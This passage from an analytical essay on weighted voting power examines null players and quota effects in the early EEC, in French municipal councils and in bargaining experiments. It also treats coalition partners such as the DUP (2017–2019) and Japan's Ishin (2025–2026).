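The result assumes that all six governments could talk to one another, that every pair was equally likely to talk next, and that the two sides of a decisive conversation deserve equal credit. Luxembourg needs at least two contacts for its position value to be above zero, because if it spoke only to Belgium, it could never connect one government with another. Since the Dutch could just as well have heard from the Belgians directly, 0.1003 is a poor measure of the value of Luxembourg's diplomacy.

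*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* also draws on models in which a null player gains by making proposals, and says that Luxembourg undoubtedly had some chance to make them. But the pure 12-vote rule applied only where the treaty required a proposal from the Commission. Luxembourg, like any member, could suggest compromises and join in asking the Commission for a draft, but it had no right of its own to put a proposal to the vote. The argument is therefore weakest for the decisions in which Luxembourg was a null player.

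### What Luxembourg obtained

The best-documented evidence of Luxembourg's influence comes from the same crisis. According to Deschamps, the German, Italian and Dutch delegations wanted to carry on as normal at the July meeting, but Belgium and Luxembourg kept the Council from taking any decisions. Belgium could have blocked a weighted vote without the help of Luxembourg, a null player. With France away, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium together had exactly the 12 votes required, so a proposal needed the support of all four.

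Luxembourg contributed later by chairing the Council, a role that had little to do with its votes. The presidency rotated every six months in alphabetical order, and Luxembourg's turn began on 1 January 1966. France agreed to come back for a meeting in Luxembourg, chaired by Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* reports, from Werner's memoirs, that the talks were based on a text his delegation had drafted, which pairs of ministers from the other states then revised. Deschamps credits Werner with keeping the atmosphere cordial and knowing when to break off a debate so that delegations could confer.

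Some of this praise needs discounting. Werner's memoirs are hardly a neutral source, and neither is eu2005.lu, the website of a later Luxembourg presidency, which calls his approach the measure for all presidencies that followed. Werner had at first said that he did not intend to mediate. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, had been trying to bring the two sides together since September, and he favoured stating the disagreement openly, as the final text did. Belgium, which had a pivotal vote, mediated at least as actively as Luxembourg. The episode shows that a null player can be useful to everyone at the right moment, but not that being null made no difference.

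The outcome suited Luxembourg only in part. Its government had insisted on following the treaties to the letter, and the compromise changed no article. But the compromise tied the Commission more closely to the Council and limited the Commission's right of initiative. This was a loss for Luxembourg, whose strongest protection was the rule that only a unanimous Council could amend the Commission's proposals.

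There is less evidence from outside the crisis. Werner led the work on the 1970 plan for European monetary union that carries his name. Antonakakis and colleagues cite a finding by Kauppi and Widgrén that voting power accounts for almost 90% of the variation in member states' shares of the Community budget. The data begin in 1976, when Luxembourg was no longer a null player, so they can't be used to test whether a null player receives no money.

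Deschamps writes that Belgium and Luxembourg never meant to give up majority voting, which they regarded as the best guarantee of balance between small and large countries. Luxembourg could have had good reason to support the 12-vote rule even though its own vote never affected the result. Under unanimity, a proposal passes in only one of the 64 possible combinations of votes. Under the 12-vote rule it passes in 14, and Luxembourg votes yes in half of those. A country that wanted the Community to act and seldom disagreed with the Commission's proposals could reasonably prefer more decisions to a veto over them. Weiler writes that in the late 1990s Luxembourg's negotiators generally took positions close to the Commission's proposals or the majority view, except on a few matters of particular national interest.

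The textbook claim that Luxembourg was powerless is true of votes under the 12-vote rule, where its single vote could not affect the result, and arguments about blocs or conversations don't change that. But the claim is wrong about the country's overall position from 1958 to 1972, mainly because the treaty gave Luxembourg a veto over most decisions until 1966 and over amendments throughout. Those vetoes are legal rights that anyone can look up, while the figures of about 10% for the bloc and for the chain of talks depend on assumptions about behaviour, and what happened in 1965 contradicts the more important of the two.

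## How power changes when the winning threshold moves

Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome at a quota of 12, but it could have at 11 or 13. Small councils regularly see sudden losses of power like this. In councils of four or five members, null players are common even under simple majority. In a council of any size, if the smallest member has fewer votes than each of the others, at least one quota makes it a null player. Null players are much less likely in large councils, provided that the quota is well away from the extremes.

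### Steps at the coalition totals

From 1992 to 2005, three municipalities in Normandy shared a 15-seat council. Pont-Hébert had 7 seats, La Meauffe 5 and Rampan 3, and a majority required 8. *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) shows which of the three were interchangeable for each possible quota. The table adds each municipality's Shapley–Shubik index.

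| Quota | Smallest winning groups | Pont-Hébert (7) | La Meauffe (5) | Rampan (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Any one municipality | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4–5 | Pont-Hébert alone, or La Meauffe alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6–7 | Pont-Hébert alone, or the other two together | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 8 | Any two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 9–10 | Pont-Hébert with either of the others | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 11–12 | Pont-Hébert with La Meauffe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
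| 13–15 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The municipalities can form seven groups, with totals of 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15 seats. Raising the quota from 11 to 12 leaves the same groups winning, because no group has exactly 11 seats. Raising it to 13 makes Pont-Hébert and La Meauffe a losing pair, because together they have 12. A municipality's index can therefore change only when the quota passes one of these totals. With its 3 seats, Rampan would have had an index of 1/3 at a quota of 8, 1/6 at 9, zero at 11 and 1/3 again at 13.

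The table is the same read from the top or from the bottom because each player has the same index at a quota of q as at W − q + 1, where W is the total number of votes. A group needs W − q + 1 votes to block a proposal when the quota is q, since that leaves the other players with at most q − 1. At a quota of 11, 5 of the 15 seats are enough to block. If a player completes a winning group in one order of joining, it completes a blocking group in the reverse order, so the two counts are equal. Results about very low quotas, at which two opposing groups could both win, therefore also apply to realistic high ones.

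Rampan's index jumps as the quota changes and is not 20% at any single quota, but its average over all fifteen quotas is 3/15, or 20%, exactly its share of the seats. This is because Rampan is pivotal at exactly three quotas in every order of the players, one for each of its seats. For example, if the players ahead of it have 5 seats, it is pivotal at quotas of 6, 7 and 8.

*On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) connects this pattern to the division of a bankrupt estate. Suppose creditors claim 7, 5 and 3 euros, and a court pays them in full, in random order, until the money runs out. Each creditor's Shapley value is its expected payment. When the estate grows by one euro to E, a creditor's expected gain equals its Shapley–Shubik index at a quota of E. A null player corresponds to a creditor who gains nothing from the extra euro, such as the creditor claiming 3 euros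 when the estate grows from 11 to 12.

### Two rivals under a two-thirds rule

Rampan had zero power at a quota of 11 even without a dictator. If no player in a three-player game can win alone, the smallest player is null exactly when the two largest can win together but the largest and the smallest cannot (Keszthelyi, 2024, *Null players in weighted voting*).

When the quota is higher than a simple majority, a small third player can be null even if neither of its two larger rivals can win alone, because it has too few votes to help either of them reach the quota. Suppose again that A, B and C have 100 votes between them and that C has 4, but that a decision now needs 67. At 48–48, A and C have only 52 votes, so the rivals can win only by agreeing with each other and C is null. C remains null until A has 63 votes. While A has 63 to 66 votes, a lead of 30 to 36 over B, C can help A reach 67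 and has an index of 1/6. At 67 votes A wins alone, and C is null again.

A two-thirds rule therefore reverses much of the earlier pattern, because C has no power while the rivals are close and gains some only when one of them is far ahead. The claim that a small player benefits from a close rivalry holds only when the quota is near half.

### A player's best and worst quotas

Zick, Skopalik and Elkind (2011) proved in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota* that a player's Shapley–Shubik index is highest when the quota equals its weight. At a quota of w, a player with w votes can win alone, so it is pivotal in any order where the players ahead of it have fewer than w votes in total. If it is pivotal in some order at a lower quota, it is also pivotal in that order at w.

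At a quota q higher than w, a player with w votes is pivotal when the players ahead of it have at least q − w votes but fewer than q. Suppose we move players one by one from the front of such an order to behind this player, keeping them in the same order and ahead of everyone already behind it, until those moved have at least q − w votes in total. Fewer than w votes then remain ahead, so the player is pivotal in the new order at a quota of w. Different original orders produce different new orders, so the player cannot be pivotal in more orders at q than at w.

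By symmetry, the index reaches the same peak at a quota of W − w + 1, the lowest that gives the player a veto. At a quota one vote lower, the other players can win without it if they all vote together. A player's best and worst quotas are therefore often one vote apart. For example, Rampan is a null player at a quota of 12 and has a veto at 13.

Zick and colleagues illustrated this with a game of twenty players whose weights, drawn at random between 1 and 40, sum to 439. They followed a player with 23 votes. Its power index is highest at quotas of 23 and 417 and lowest at 24 and, by symmetry, 416. By a direct count, the index is 7.9% at the peaks and 3.0% at the low points, so raising the quota from 23 to 24 removes more than half of the player's power. For quotas between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the total, however, the index stays very close to 5.2%, the player's share of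 the votes.

A player's power can be lowest at a quota other than one vote above its weight. Zick and colleagues ran 100 trials with thirty players for each of three ways of drawing the weights. When the weights were clustered, a player's index was usually lowest either at one vote above its weight or at a quota of 1, where every player has equal power. When the weights were spread evenly between 1 and 40, it was often lowest at some other quota. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that anyone who wants to weaken a player set the quota one vote above its weight if the player is among the smallest 70% to 80%, and at 1 if it is larger.

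The rule always works for a player with fewer votes than any other. If that player has w votes, it is null at a quota of w + 1, because each of the others can win alone and it cannot. It is also null at W − w, because the others can win without it only if they all agree, and the small player has too few votes to replace any one that refuses. In the twenty-player game, the player with 1 vote is null at a quota of 438 and has a veto, with 5% of the power, at 439.

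A change of quota can take only a limited amount of power from a small player. Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, cite a result that the power index of the i-th smallest of n players can vary by at most 1/(n − i + 1). At least n − i others have as much power as that player, so its share can never exceed this limit. The smallest of three players can lose up to a third of all the power, and the smallest of thirty up to 3.3%.

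Zick and colleagues conclude that large players are the most exposed to changes in the quota, and that small players are fairly safe as long as the quota stays near half. This is a reasonable conclusion from games with twenty or thirty players, none of them dominant, but it does not hold for three players, where moving the quota from 8 to 9 halved Rampan's index.

### Weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on

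Some sets of weights make a player null at regular intervals. The simplest has three players with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

| Quota | Player with 1 | Player with 2 | Player with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The player with 1 vote is null at every even quota, for the same reason as Luxembourg: the others' totals are always even.

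We can extend this reasoning to the other players by writing totals in binary. When the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of a group's total show which players are in it. A total of 13, for instance, is 1101, so the group includes the players with 8, 4 and 1 but not the player with 2. Suppose the quota is 16. The player with 8 votes is pivotal only if the others in the group have a total between 8 and 15. In binary these totals run from 1000 to 1111, and all of them have a 1 in the eights place, so any group with such a total already includes that player. The player is therefore null, as it is at every multiple of 16. In general, a player is null whenever the quota is a multiple of twice its weight. Zick and colleagues also show that a player's power index has a local peak wherever the quota is an odd multiple of its weight.

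The pattern holds whenever each player outweighs all the smaller ones combined, so it doesn't depend on these exact weights, which no real council is likely to have. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) shows that power in any such game can be derived from the case where the weights are powers of two, and that elections tend to produce such games when each party is less than half as popular as the next larger one. The largest party then usually has an outright majority, so under simple majority no other party has any power.

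### How often somebody is null

How often null players occur depends on which sets of weights one counts. A common assumption is that every division of the votes is equally likely. Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) used this assumption in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* to calculate how often each type of three-player game occurs at each quota. The next table follows from their formulas. Its last column gives the smallest player's normalised Banzhaf index, averaged over all divisions of the votes.

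| Quota | One player can win alone | At least one player is null | At least one is null, if nobody can win alone | Smallest player's average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 48% | 60% | 23% | 8.5% |
| 66.7% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 19% | 75% | 69% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 48% | 46% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

At every quota in the table up to 75%, at least 60% of three-player games have a null player, but the reason changes as the quota rises. Near 50%, it is nearly always that one player can win alone. At 75%, it is usually that the smallest and largest players together fall short of the quota. The fourth column peaks at about 70%, at a quota near 77%.

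Leaving out games with a dictator makes sense for many real councils. French law, for example, bars any municipality from holding more than half the seats on a shared council. Under simple majority, leaving out these games removes all null players when there are three players, but not when there are four. Without a dictator, the smallest of four players is null when it and the largest together have fewer votes than the middle two. This happens in a quarter of all divisions of the votes. Nobody can win alone in half of all divisions, so half of the four-player games without a dictator have a null player. With five players, the share is 53%.

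Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013), in *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, called the probability of a dummy player under simple majority "surprisingly high". Later work by the same group covered other quotas and up to fifteen players and, according to Keszthelyi, found that the probability is very sensitive to the quota and can be very high.

These percentages describe imaginary councils with randomly drawn weights, whereas a real council that sets seats by population may have many members of similar size, or one that dominates. Real councils with dummy players are still easy to find. A textbook from Macmillan describes the board that Banzhaf used to draw attention to the problem, which had a quota of 16 and weights of 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1. Three of its six supervisors were dummy players. With a quota of 17, all three would have been pivotal, because members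 with 9 and 7 votes would have needed one more vote to win.

Other councils come very close to having a dummy player. Béal and colleagues report that in 2020 the council of Grand Pontarlier, in eastern France, had 34 seats, with 18 needed for a majority. Pontarlier had 16 seats, Doubs 3, seven municipalities 2 each and Vuillecin 1. Vuillecin's seat could change the result only if all the other municipalities opposed Pontarlier, one of the 512 ways the other nine could vote.

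Penrose's limit theorem suggests that null players should become rarer under simple majority as councils grow, if no member dominates. The high percentages for four and five players are therefore weak evidence about parliaments with many parties of modest size.

### Why averages look smooth

When the weights are fixed, a tiny change in the quota can sharply change a power index. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) gives this as a reason to study expected values over random weights. Boratyn and colleagues average the Banzhaf index over random weights and find that the erratic behaviour disappears. They prove that any index averaged this way follows a chain of polynomial curves as the quota changes. For three players, the curves are parabolas.

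The smooth curve is an average over games that differ widely. At a quota of two thirds, the smallest of three players has an average power of 6.7%, but it has no power in two thirds of the games and 20% in the rest. Within each game, power still changes in steps, and only when the quota passes a coalition's total. These totals differ from game to game, so a small rise in the quota changes power in only a few games, and the average barely moves. C's chance of being pivotal declined gradually under an uncertain margin for the same reason.

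Boratyn and colleagues sensibly recommend such averages for designing rules, since the people who choose a quota often do not know how the votes will be divided later. A player who already knows the weights can learn very little about its own position from the average, because its actual power changes in steps as the quota moves.

Some steps remain in the averages. Oren and colleagues studied elections in which every voter picks a party at random, so all parties get nearly the same number of votes. With 10,000 voters and 30 parties, each party gets about 333 votes, any two get about 667 and any three about 1,000. The totals cluster around multiples of 333, and so do the steps. When the quota falls between these clusters, all the parties tend to have equal power. When the quota is at a low multiple and there are many parties, the weakest party can expect only about half of an equal share of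 power, although it has almost as many votes as the strongest. This gap mostly closes when the quota is near half of the total vote.

In a three-party contest, raising the quota can leave a party with nearly a third of the votes powerless. Suppose that 300 voters divide 101, 101 and 98. At a quota of 150, any two parties can win together, so all three are equally powerful. At a quota of 200, the two larger parties can still win together with 202 votes, but either of them has only 199 with the third. The third party is then a null player, although it has only three fewer votes than each of its rivals.

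Averages also don't limit how far power can differ from vote share in a particular game. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* shows that the large players' combined power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, can exceed their share of the votes by at most a small constant factor. The Banzhaf index has no such limit.

### How hard it is to know one's own position

It can be hard to tell whether a player is null, even when all the weights and the quota are known. Keszthelyi cites a proof by Matsui and Matsui that the problem is coNP-complete. One group for which the player is pivotal is enough to prove that it isn't null, but proving that it is null requires ruling out every group, and with 40 other players there are about 1.1 trillion. Nobody has found a method that does this quickly in all cases.

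The difficulty arises only when the weights are very large. When they are small whole numbers, it is enough to list the totals that the other players can reach, adding one player at a time and crossing out duplicates. In the twenty-player game, this takes fewer than 10,000 steps for any player, compared with 524,288 possible groups of the other players. With Rampan and a quota of 11, the other players, Pont-Hébert and La Meauffe, can reach totals of 0, 5, 7 and 12. Rampan could be pivotal only at a total of 8, 9 or 10, so it is null.

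A polynomial can store the same list. Multiplying (1 + x⁷) by (1 + x⁵) gives 1 + x⁵ + x⁷ + x¹². Each exponent is a total, and its coefficient is the number of groups with that total. At a quota of 8, Rampan is pivotal for groups with totals from 5 to 7. Two of the four groups fall in that range, so its Banzhaf index is 1/2. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) develops this kind of algebra into methods for computing both indices.

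Zick and colleagues show that checking whether the current quota is the best one for a given player is coNP-hard, although finding a best quota is trivial, because the player's own weight always works. They also cite a fast method for deciding whether any quota would make a given player null. When the weights are large, it may therefore be easier for the people who write the rules to find out whether they could make a member powerless than for the member to find out whether the current quota already does.

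A third player between two rivals can easily work out whether it is pivotal by comparing a few sums of weights with the quota. If it misjudges its position, this is probably because it does not know the weights or the quota.

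## What players without a pivotal vote receive in experiments and parliaments

Experiments can directly measure what a player without a pivotal vote receives, because the experimenter sets the votes, the quota and the prize. This is harder to measure in parliaments, where an election that widens a majority usually also changes the coalition partner's seats and the government's plans.

### Contests that one player could win alone

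The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff ran an early test in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957). In thirty groups of three, students raced counters along a board for a prize of 100 points. On each throw of a die, every player moved the number thrown multiplied by their own weight, so the heaviest player was sure to win if nobody formed an alliance. Two players could ally at any time by adding their weights and agreeing how to split the prize. Each group played three games with each of six sets of weights, and the table shows the four sets in which player A was heavier than either rival.

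| Weights of A, B, C | A and B allied | A and C allied | B and C allied | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 62 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 60 |

In the first two rows, B and C together outweigh A, and nearly every game produced an alliance. In the last two rows, A outweighs B and C combined, which makes them null players, and about two thirds of the games produced no alliance. This is roughly what the step view predicts. But in 43 of the 180 games in the last two rows, A agreed to share a prize it was certain to win, and in another 15, B and C made a pact that could not succeed.

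Some of these pointless deals may come from the experiments' design. David Kline, in a thesis on the early studies, objected that the points were worth little to the players. He also thought the rules pushed players into hasty alliances, because the first two to agree became the winning side.

### Moving the quota by one vote

Two experiments at the University of Nottingham used proper voting rules and paid players in cash. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, had 160 students divide 120 points in groups of three or four. Any player could make or revise a proposal at any time, and the first proposal to reach the quota took effect. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, used the same three games and number of students, but followed the Baron–Ferejohn procedure, with a randomly chosen proposer and a limit of twenty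 rounds. In both experiments the students played ten times, with new groups and roles each time, and could not talk.

The table gives average earnings in points. The "last four" columns cover the last four of the ten games, when the players had some experience.

| Game | Player | Shapley–Shubik prediction | Free proposals, all games | Free proposals, last four | Random proposer, all games | Random proposer, last four |
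|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 3 votes | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| | 2 votes (each) | 40 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 3 votes | 80 | 80.6 | 91.1 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| | 2 votes (each) | 20 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 25.2 | 20.6 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 3 votes | 50 | 59.7 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| | 2 votes (each) | 30 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| | 1 vote | 10 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

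The first two games have the same votes and differ only in the quota. At a quota of 4 any two players can win, and at 5 the player with three votes has a veto. C's position changed in the same way when A's lead grew from 49–47 to 50–46. Among experienced players, raising the quota by one vote cut the average earnings of a player with two votes from 36.4 points to 14.4 under free proposals, and from 39.6 to 20.6 with a random proposer. The index predicts a fall from 40 to 20.

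With a random proposer and no penalty for delay, the bargaining model predicts that the veto player ends up with 118 points and the two small players with 1 each, but in the experiment the small players kept about 20 each. They turned down many poor offers, and the veto player was not patient enough, or not greedy enough, to wait for better terms. A player who is still pivotal but competes with another player for its role seems to lose about as much as the index implies, and much less than the theory of patient bargaining predicts.

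Neither experiment included a quota at which one player could win alone, so they test the first step down and not the last one.

### A pivotal member that earned almost nothing

The third game adds a member with one vote. This member is not a null player, because the two players with two votes each can reach the quota of 5 with its help. Its index is 1/12, or 10 of the 120 points. Adding this member also removes the veto, and the players with two votes gained as a result, as the paradox of new members predicts.

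The new member earned 0.9 points in the last four games under free proposals. The player with three votes could reach the quota without it by agreeing with just one player who had two. Coalitions that relied on the new member formed in only 8 of 160 games, and in one of the last 64. A power index counts every coalition in which a player could be pivotal, including those that rarely form, as was the case for all of the new member's.

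When a computer chose the proposer, the same member earned 7.7 points. It now had a one-in-four chance of putting a proposal to the vote, and when its own proposal included only the two other players it needed, it kept 34 points on average. In the theoretical solution, it expects to earn points only when it proposes, because nobody else ever makes it an offer. The gap between 0.9 and 7.7 points is therefore a fair estimate of what a guaranteed chance to propose was worth, about 6% of the prize. That is a meaningful amount for a player with one vote in eight, though the model predicted that the member would earn 14.5 points.

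Drouvelis and colleagues calculate that Luxembourg, a true null player under the 1958 rules, would have received an average of 4.8% of the prize if each of the six governments had been equally likely to propose. In fact, the Commission made the proposals.

### Payments to players who add nothing

None of the players in the Nottingham games was null. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, tested a null player at the University of Zurich. Two players could share 100 points if both agreed, and the third added nothing, which makes the game [2; 1, 1, 0]. The 36 students in this part of the study played five rounds of five minutes each, bargaining in groups of three in a public chat. Students who had done badly on an earlier task were more likely to get the null role, so the stronger players could feel they had earned their position.

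The null player received 20 points on average, and more than zero in 48 of the 60 outcomes, although under every standard theory it should get nothing. The amounts clustered at 0, 10, 20, 30 and an equal one-third share.

This generosity has at least three possible explanations. The null player might have earned its points by making proposals, the others might not have understood how weak it was, or they might have thought it unfair to leave someone with nothing. The first explanation has little support. The null player could make proposals, but the other two players could ignore it and split the points between themselves.

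De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, isolated the third explanation with an experiment that excluded bargaining. They asked people to divide money among three others, who could neither argue nor make offers. The deciders received the same fee whatever they chose. In one question, the first two recipients were worth $60 together, and the third added nothing to any group.

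| How the recipients came by their value | Number of deciders | Null recipient's average share |
|---|---|---|
| They answered quiz questions | 83 | 19% |
| The experimenters assigned it at random | 105 | 22% |
| They were imaginary musicians sharing a fee | 85 | 16% |

These figures leave out twelve people who had divided money unequally even when the three recipients were identical. The remaining deciders took account of what each recipient contributed, but on average they still gave some money to a recipient who contributed nothing. Their average choices lay about 37% of the way from an equal split to the Shapley value in the first two versions, and 61% in the third.

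The null player in Zurich got 20% after bargaining for itself, and the null recipients got 16% to 22% from strangers who had nothing to gain. Bargaining apparently added nothing to what a sense of fairness would have given. If so, a null player's share depends on the goodwill of the people who give it, not on leverage.

Good will may also depend on the setting. In the first game at Nottingham, 17 of 48 groups split the points equally among all their members, but in the last game only 2 did. The decline occurred in both experiments there. In Zurich the null player did as well in the last round as in the earlier ones. The Zurich students had only half as many rounds in which to become less generous, but the more important difference is probably that they could talk. Their chat was public, so two players who wanted to exclude the third had to do it in front of that player. Lu and Stancsics mention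 a 1977 experiment in which more communication also reduced what a monopolist could take.

This evidence suggests that C would receive a modest payment at best at 51–45. A does not need anyone's agreement at that margin, much like the "dictator" in experiments where one person divides a sum and the other has no say. These dictators usually give something away, but they are students dividing a few francs or dollars, while a party leader who gives away a ministry has to explain it to colleagues who wanted the job.

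### Votes that look like power

Players may also pay for votes that have no effect, because a large number looks powerful. Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) tested this in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, where groups of five bargained under the Baron–Ferejohn rules. The researchers changed the number of votes each player held but kept everyone's real power the same. Larger holdings had some effect at first, but it became small or disappeared as the players gained experience. An earlier version of the study (Maaser, Traub and Paetzel, 2017) had reported strong evidence for the illusion, so the effect seems to depend on how one analyses the data.

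Results from the game [4; 3, 2, 2] support the same conclusion. When the proposer was chosen at random, the player with three votes earned hardly more than the players with two. Under free proposals the gap was eleven points, but Montero and colleagues found that it came mostly from the low earnings of "player 3". "Player 2", who also had two votes, earned about as much as the player with three. People seem to have picked the partner with the lower player number.

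Because of the illusion, a null player with many votes, such as B at 51–45, might receive more than its power index of zero implies until its rivals have played the game a few times.

Evidence from parliaments looks less favourable to the indices than evidence from the laboratory, even though professional politicians have played this bargaining game many times. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, note that in most models a party's payoff depends on its ability to form different majorities, whereas in real negotiations parties typically receive payoffs in proportion to their votes. This could support the gradual view, but payoffs are usually measured by each governing party's share of ministries, and only parties in the government receive any. Partners could therefore receive proportional shares while they govern, even if a partner's share drops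 sharply once the government no longer needs it. Testing for such a drop requires following the same partner across an election.

### The Democratic Unionists, 2017 to 2019

The British Conservatives lost their majority in June 2017 and turned to the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest unionist party in Northern Ireland. The House of Commons has 650 members, but the seven from Sinn Féin do not take their seats, and the Speaker and three deputies do not vote. That left 639 votes and a majority of 320. The Conservatives had 316, Labour 260, the Scottish National Party 35, the Liberal Democrats 12, the DUP 10 and Plaid Cymru 4, and two members sat alone. The game was

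$$[320;\ 316,\ 260,\ 35,\ 12,\ 10,\ 4,\ 1,\ 1].$$

The Conservatives needed four more votes. Any one of the other five parties could supply them, but the two single members together could not. A majority without the Conservatives required all five parties, which had 321 votes between them. Without Plaid Cymru's four votes, they would have fallen short even with both single members.

The five parties were therefore interchangeable. If the six parties join in random order, the Conservatives are pivotal unless they come first or last, so their Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3 and each of the others has 1/15. The DUP and Labour each had an unnormalised Banzhaf index of 1/16, although Labour had 26 times as many votes. The two single members were null players.

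The DUP's position was stronger than its index value of 1/15 suggests, because none of the other four parties was willing to keep the Conservatives in office. But the index also leaves out that the DUP couldn't defeat the government just by abstaining. The Commons decides by a majority of those who vote, so if the DUP had stayed away, the Conservatives would still have won by 316 to 313. The DUP could threaten to vote with Labour and bring the government down, but it would have hated the likely replacement, because Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, had a long record of sympathy for Irish republicans.

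The Conservatives and the DUP signed an agreement on 26 June 2017. The DUP took no ministries. It promised to vote with the government on budgets, motions of confidence and Brexit laws, and in return the government promised £1 billion of extra spending in Northern Ireland, or £100 million for each DUP MP. The largest items were £400 million for infrastructure, £300 million for health and education and £150 million for broadband. The Conservatives also dropped plans to weaken the guarantee on state pensions and to means-test winter fuel payments.

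In January 2019 the government survived a motion of no confidence by 325 to 306. If the ten DUP members had voted the other way, it would have lost by one vote.

That autumn the DUP began to lose its leverage before its votes became useless. Boris Johnson, the new prime minister, agreed to a Brexit deal that put a customs border in the Irish Sea, which the DUP had fought for two years to prevent. On 19 October an amendment delaying approval passed by 322 to 306, with the DUP's ten votes deciding the result. But three days later the bill to enact the deal passed its first main vote by 329 to 299, with the DUP against it and 19 Labour members in favour. The bill would have failed if those 19 had voted with their party. Johnson had completed his majority with other members' votes, as A could at 50–46.

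In the December election the Conservatives won 365 seats and the DUP won eight, so the DUP's votes could no longer change the outcome when the Conservatives voted together. The two parties did not renew their agreement. On 20 December the Commons approved the Brexit bill by 358 to 234, again over the DUP's opposition, and it became law within weeks.

The DUP's influence over policy fell much as the step view predicts, apart from the early slippage in October. But Northern Ireland kept the money the government had promised, and the contract for the new broadband network came almost a year after the DUP's votes had stopped mattering. A partner that expects to lose its pivotal vote therefore benefits from asking for things that are hard to take back.

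### Ishin before and after February 2026

Japan is a more recent case with a different result. In October 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost Komeito, its partner of 26 years, and allied with the Japan Innovation Party, or Ishin. A majority in the 465-seat lower house is 233. The LDP had 196 seats, the Constitutional Democrats 148, Ishin 35, the Democratic Party for the People 27, Komeito 24, Reiwa 9, the Communists 8 and others 18.

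The LDP and Ishin together were two seats short of a majority, so Ishin was pivotal only when the LDP also had between 2 and 36 votes from elsewhere. If the 18 others count as separate players, Ishin's unnormalised Banzhaf index was about 17%. The Constitutional Democrats had more than four times as many seats as Ishin but almost exactly the same index.

Ishin had already used this position in February 2025, when it was still in opposition and supported the minority government's budget in exchange for free high-school tuition. The October agreement added promises to work towards cutting the number of lower-house seats by a tenth and to legislate for a back-up capital, which Ishin wants to be Osaka. Ishin chose to take no ministries, but one of its members became an adviser to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi.

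Takaichi called an election for 8 February 2026, and the LDP won 316 seats. Ishin's power index fell to zero even though it won 36 seats, one more than it had held in October.

| Parliament | Votes needed | Largest party | Partner | Partner's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2017 | 320 of 639 | 316 | 10 | 6.3% |
| Britain, December 2019 | 320 of 639 | 363 | 8 | 0% |
| Japan, October 2025 | 233 of 465 | 196 | 35 | about 17% |
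| Japan, February 2026 | 233 of 465 | 316 | 36 | 0% |

The British figures leave out members who do not vote, which is why the Conservatives have 363 and not 365.

Takaichi kept her alliance with Ishin after the election and said she wanted it to take ministries, which its leader was willing to do. Ishin still had no posts when she reappointed her existing ministers on 18 February, but she had invited it to take more than it had accepted when its votes were pivotal. Posts are therefore a poor measure of Ishin's leverage, since it had turned them down when it had more of it.

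Policy is a better measure, but Ishin had not got everything it wanted there either, even when it was stronger. In December 2025 the partners submitted a bill to cut the number of seats, but the session ended without a vote on it, and the bill lapsed when Takaichi dissolved the chamber. After February the LDP could decide alone whether to revive the idea.

### Why a null partner may keep its place

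The upper house is the obvious explanation for Ishin's survival. After the July 2025 election, the LDP had 101 of the 248 seats there and Ishin had 19. A majority is 125, so although Ishin was a dummy player in the lower house, it could still complete an upper-house majority with the LDP whenever other parties contributed between 5 and 23 votes.

For most laws this helps Ishin less than it seems to. The lower house can override the upper house with two thirds of the votes, or 310 if everyone is present, and the LDP had 316. Ishin could still speed up an ordinary bill, because the upper house can delay one for sixty days before the lower house may treat it as rejected. Its votes mattered more where no override exists. For example, both chambers must approve the governor of the central bank. A constitutional amendment, one of the LDP's oldest aims, needs two thirds of all the members of each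 chamber, which is 166 in the upper house and far more than the LDP had.

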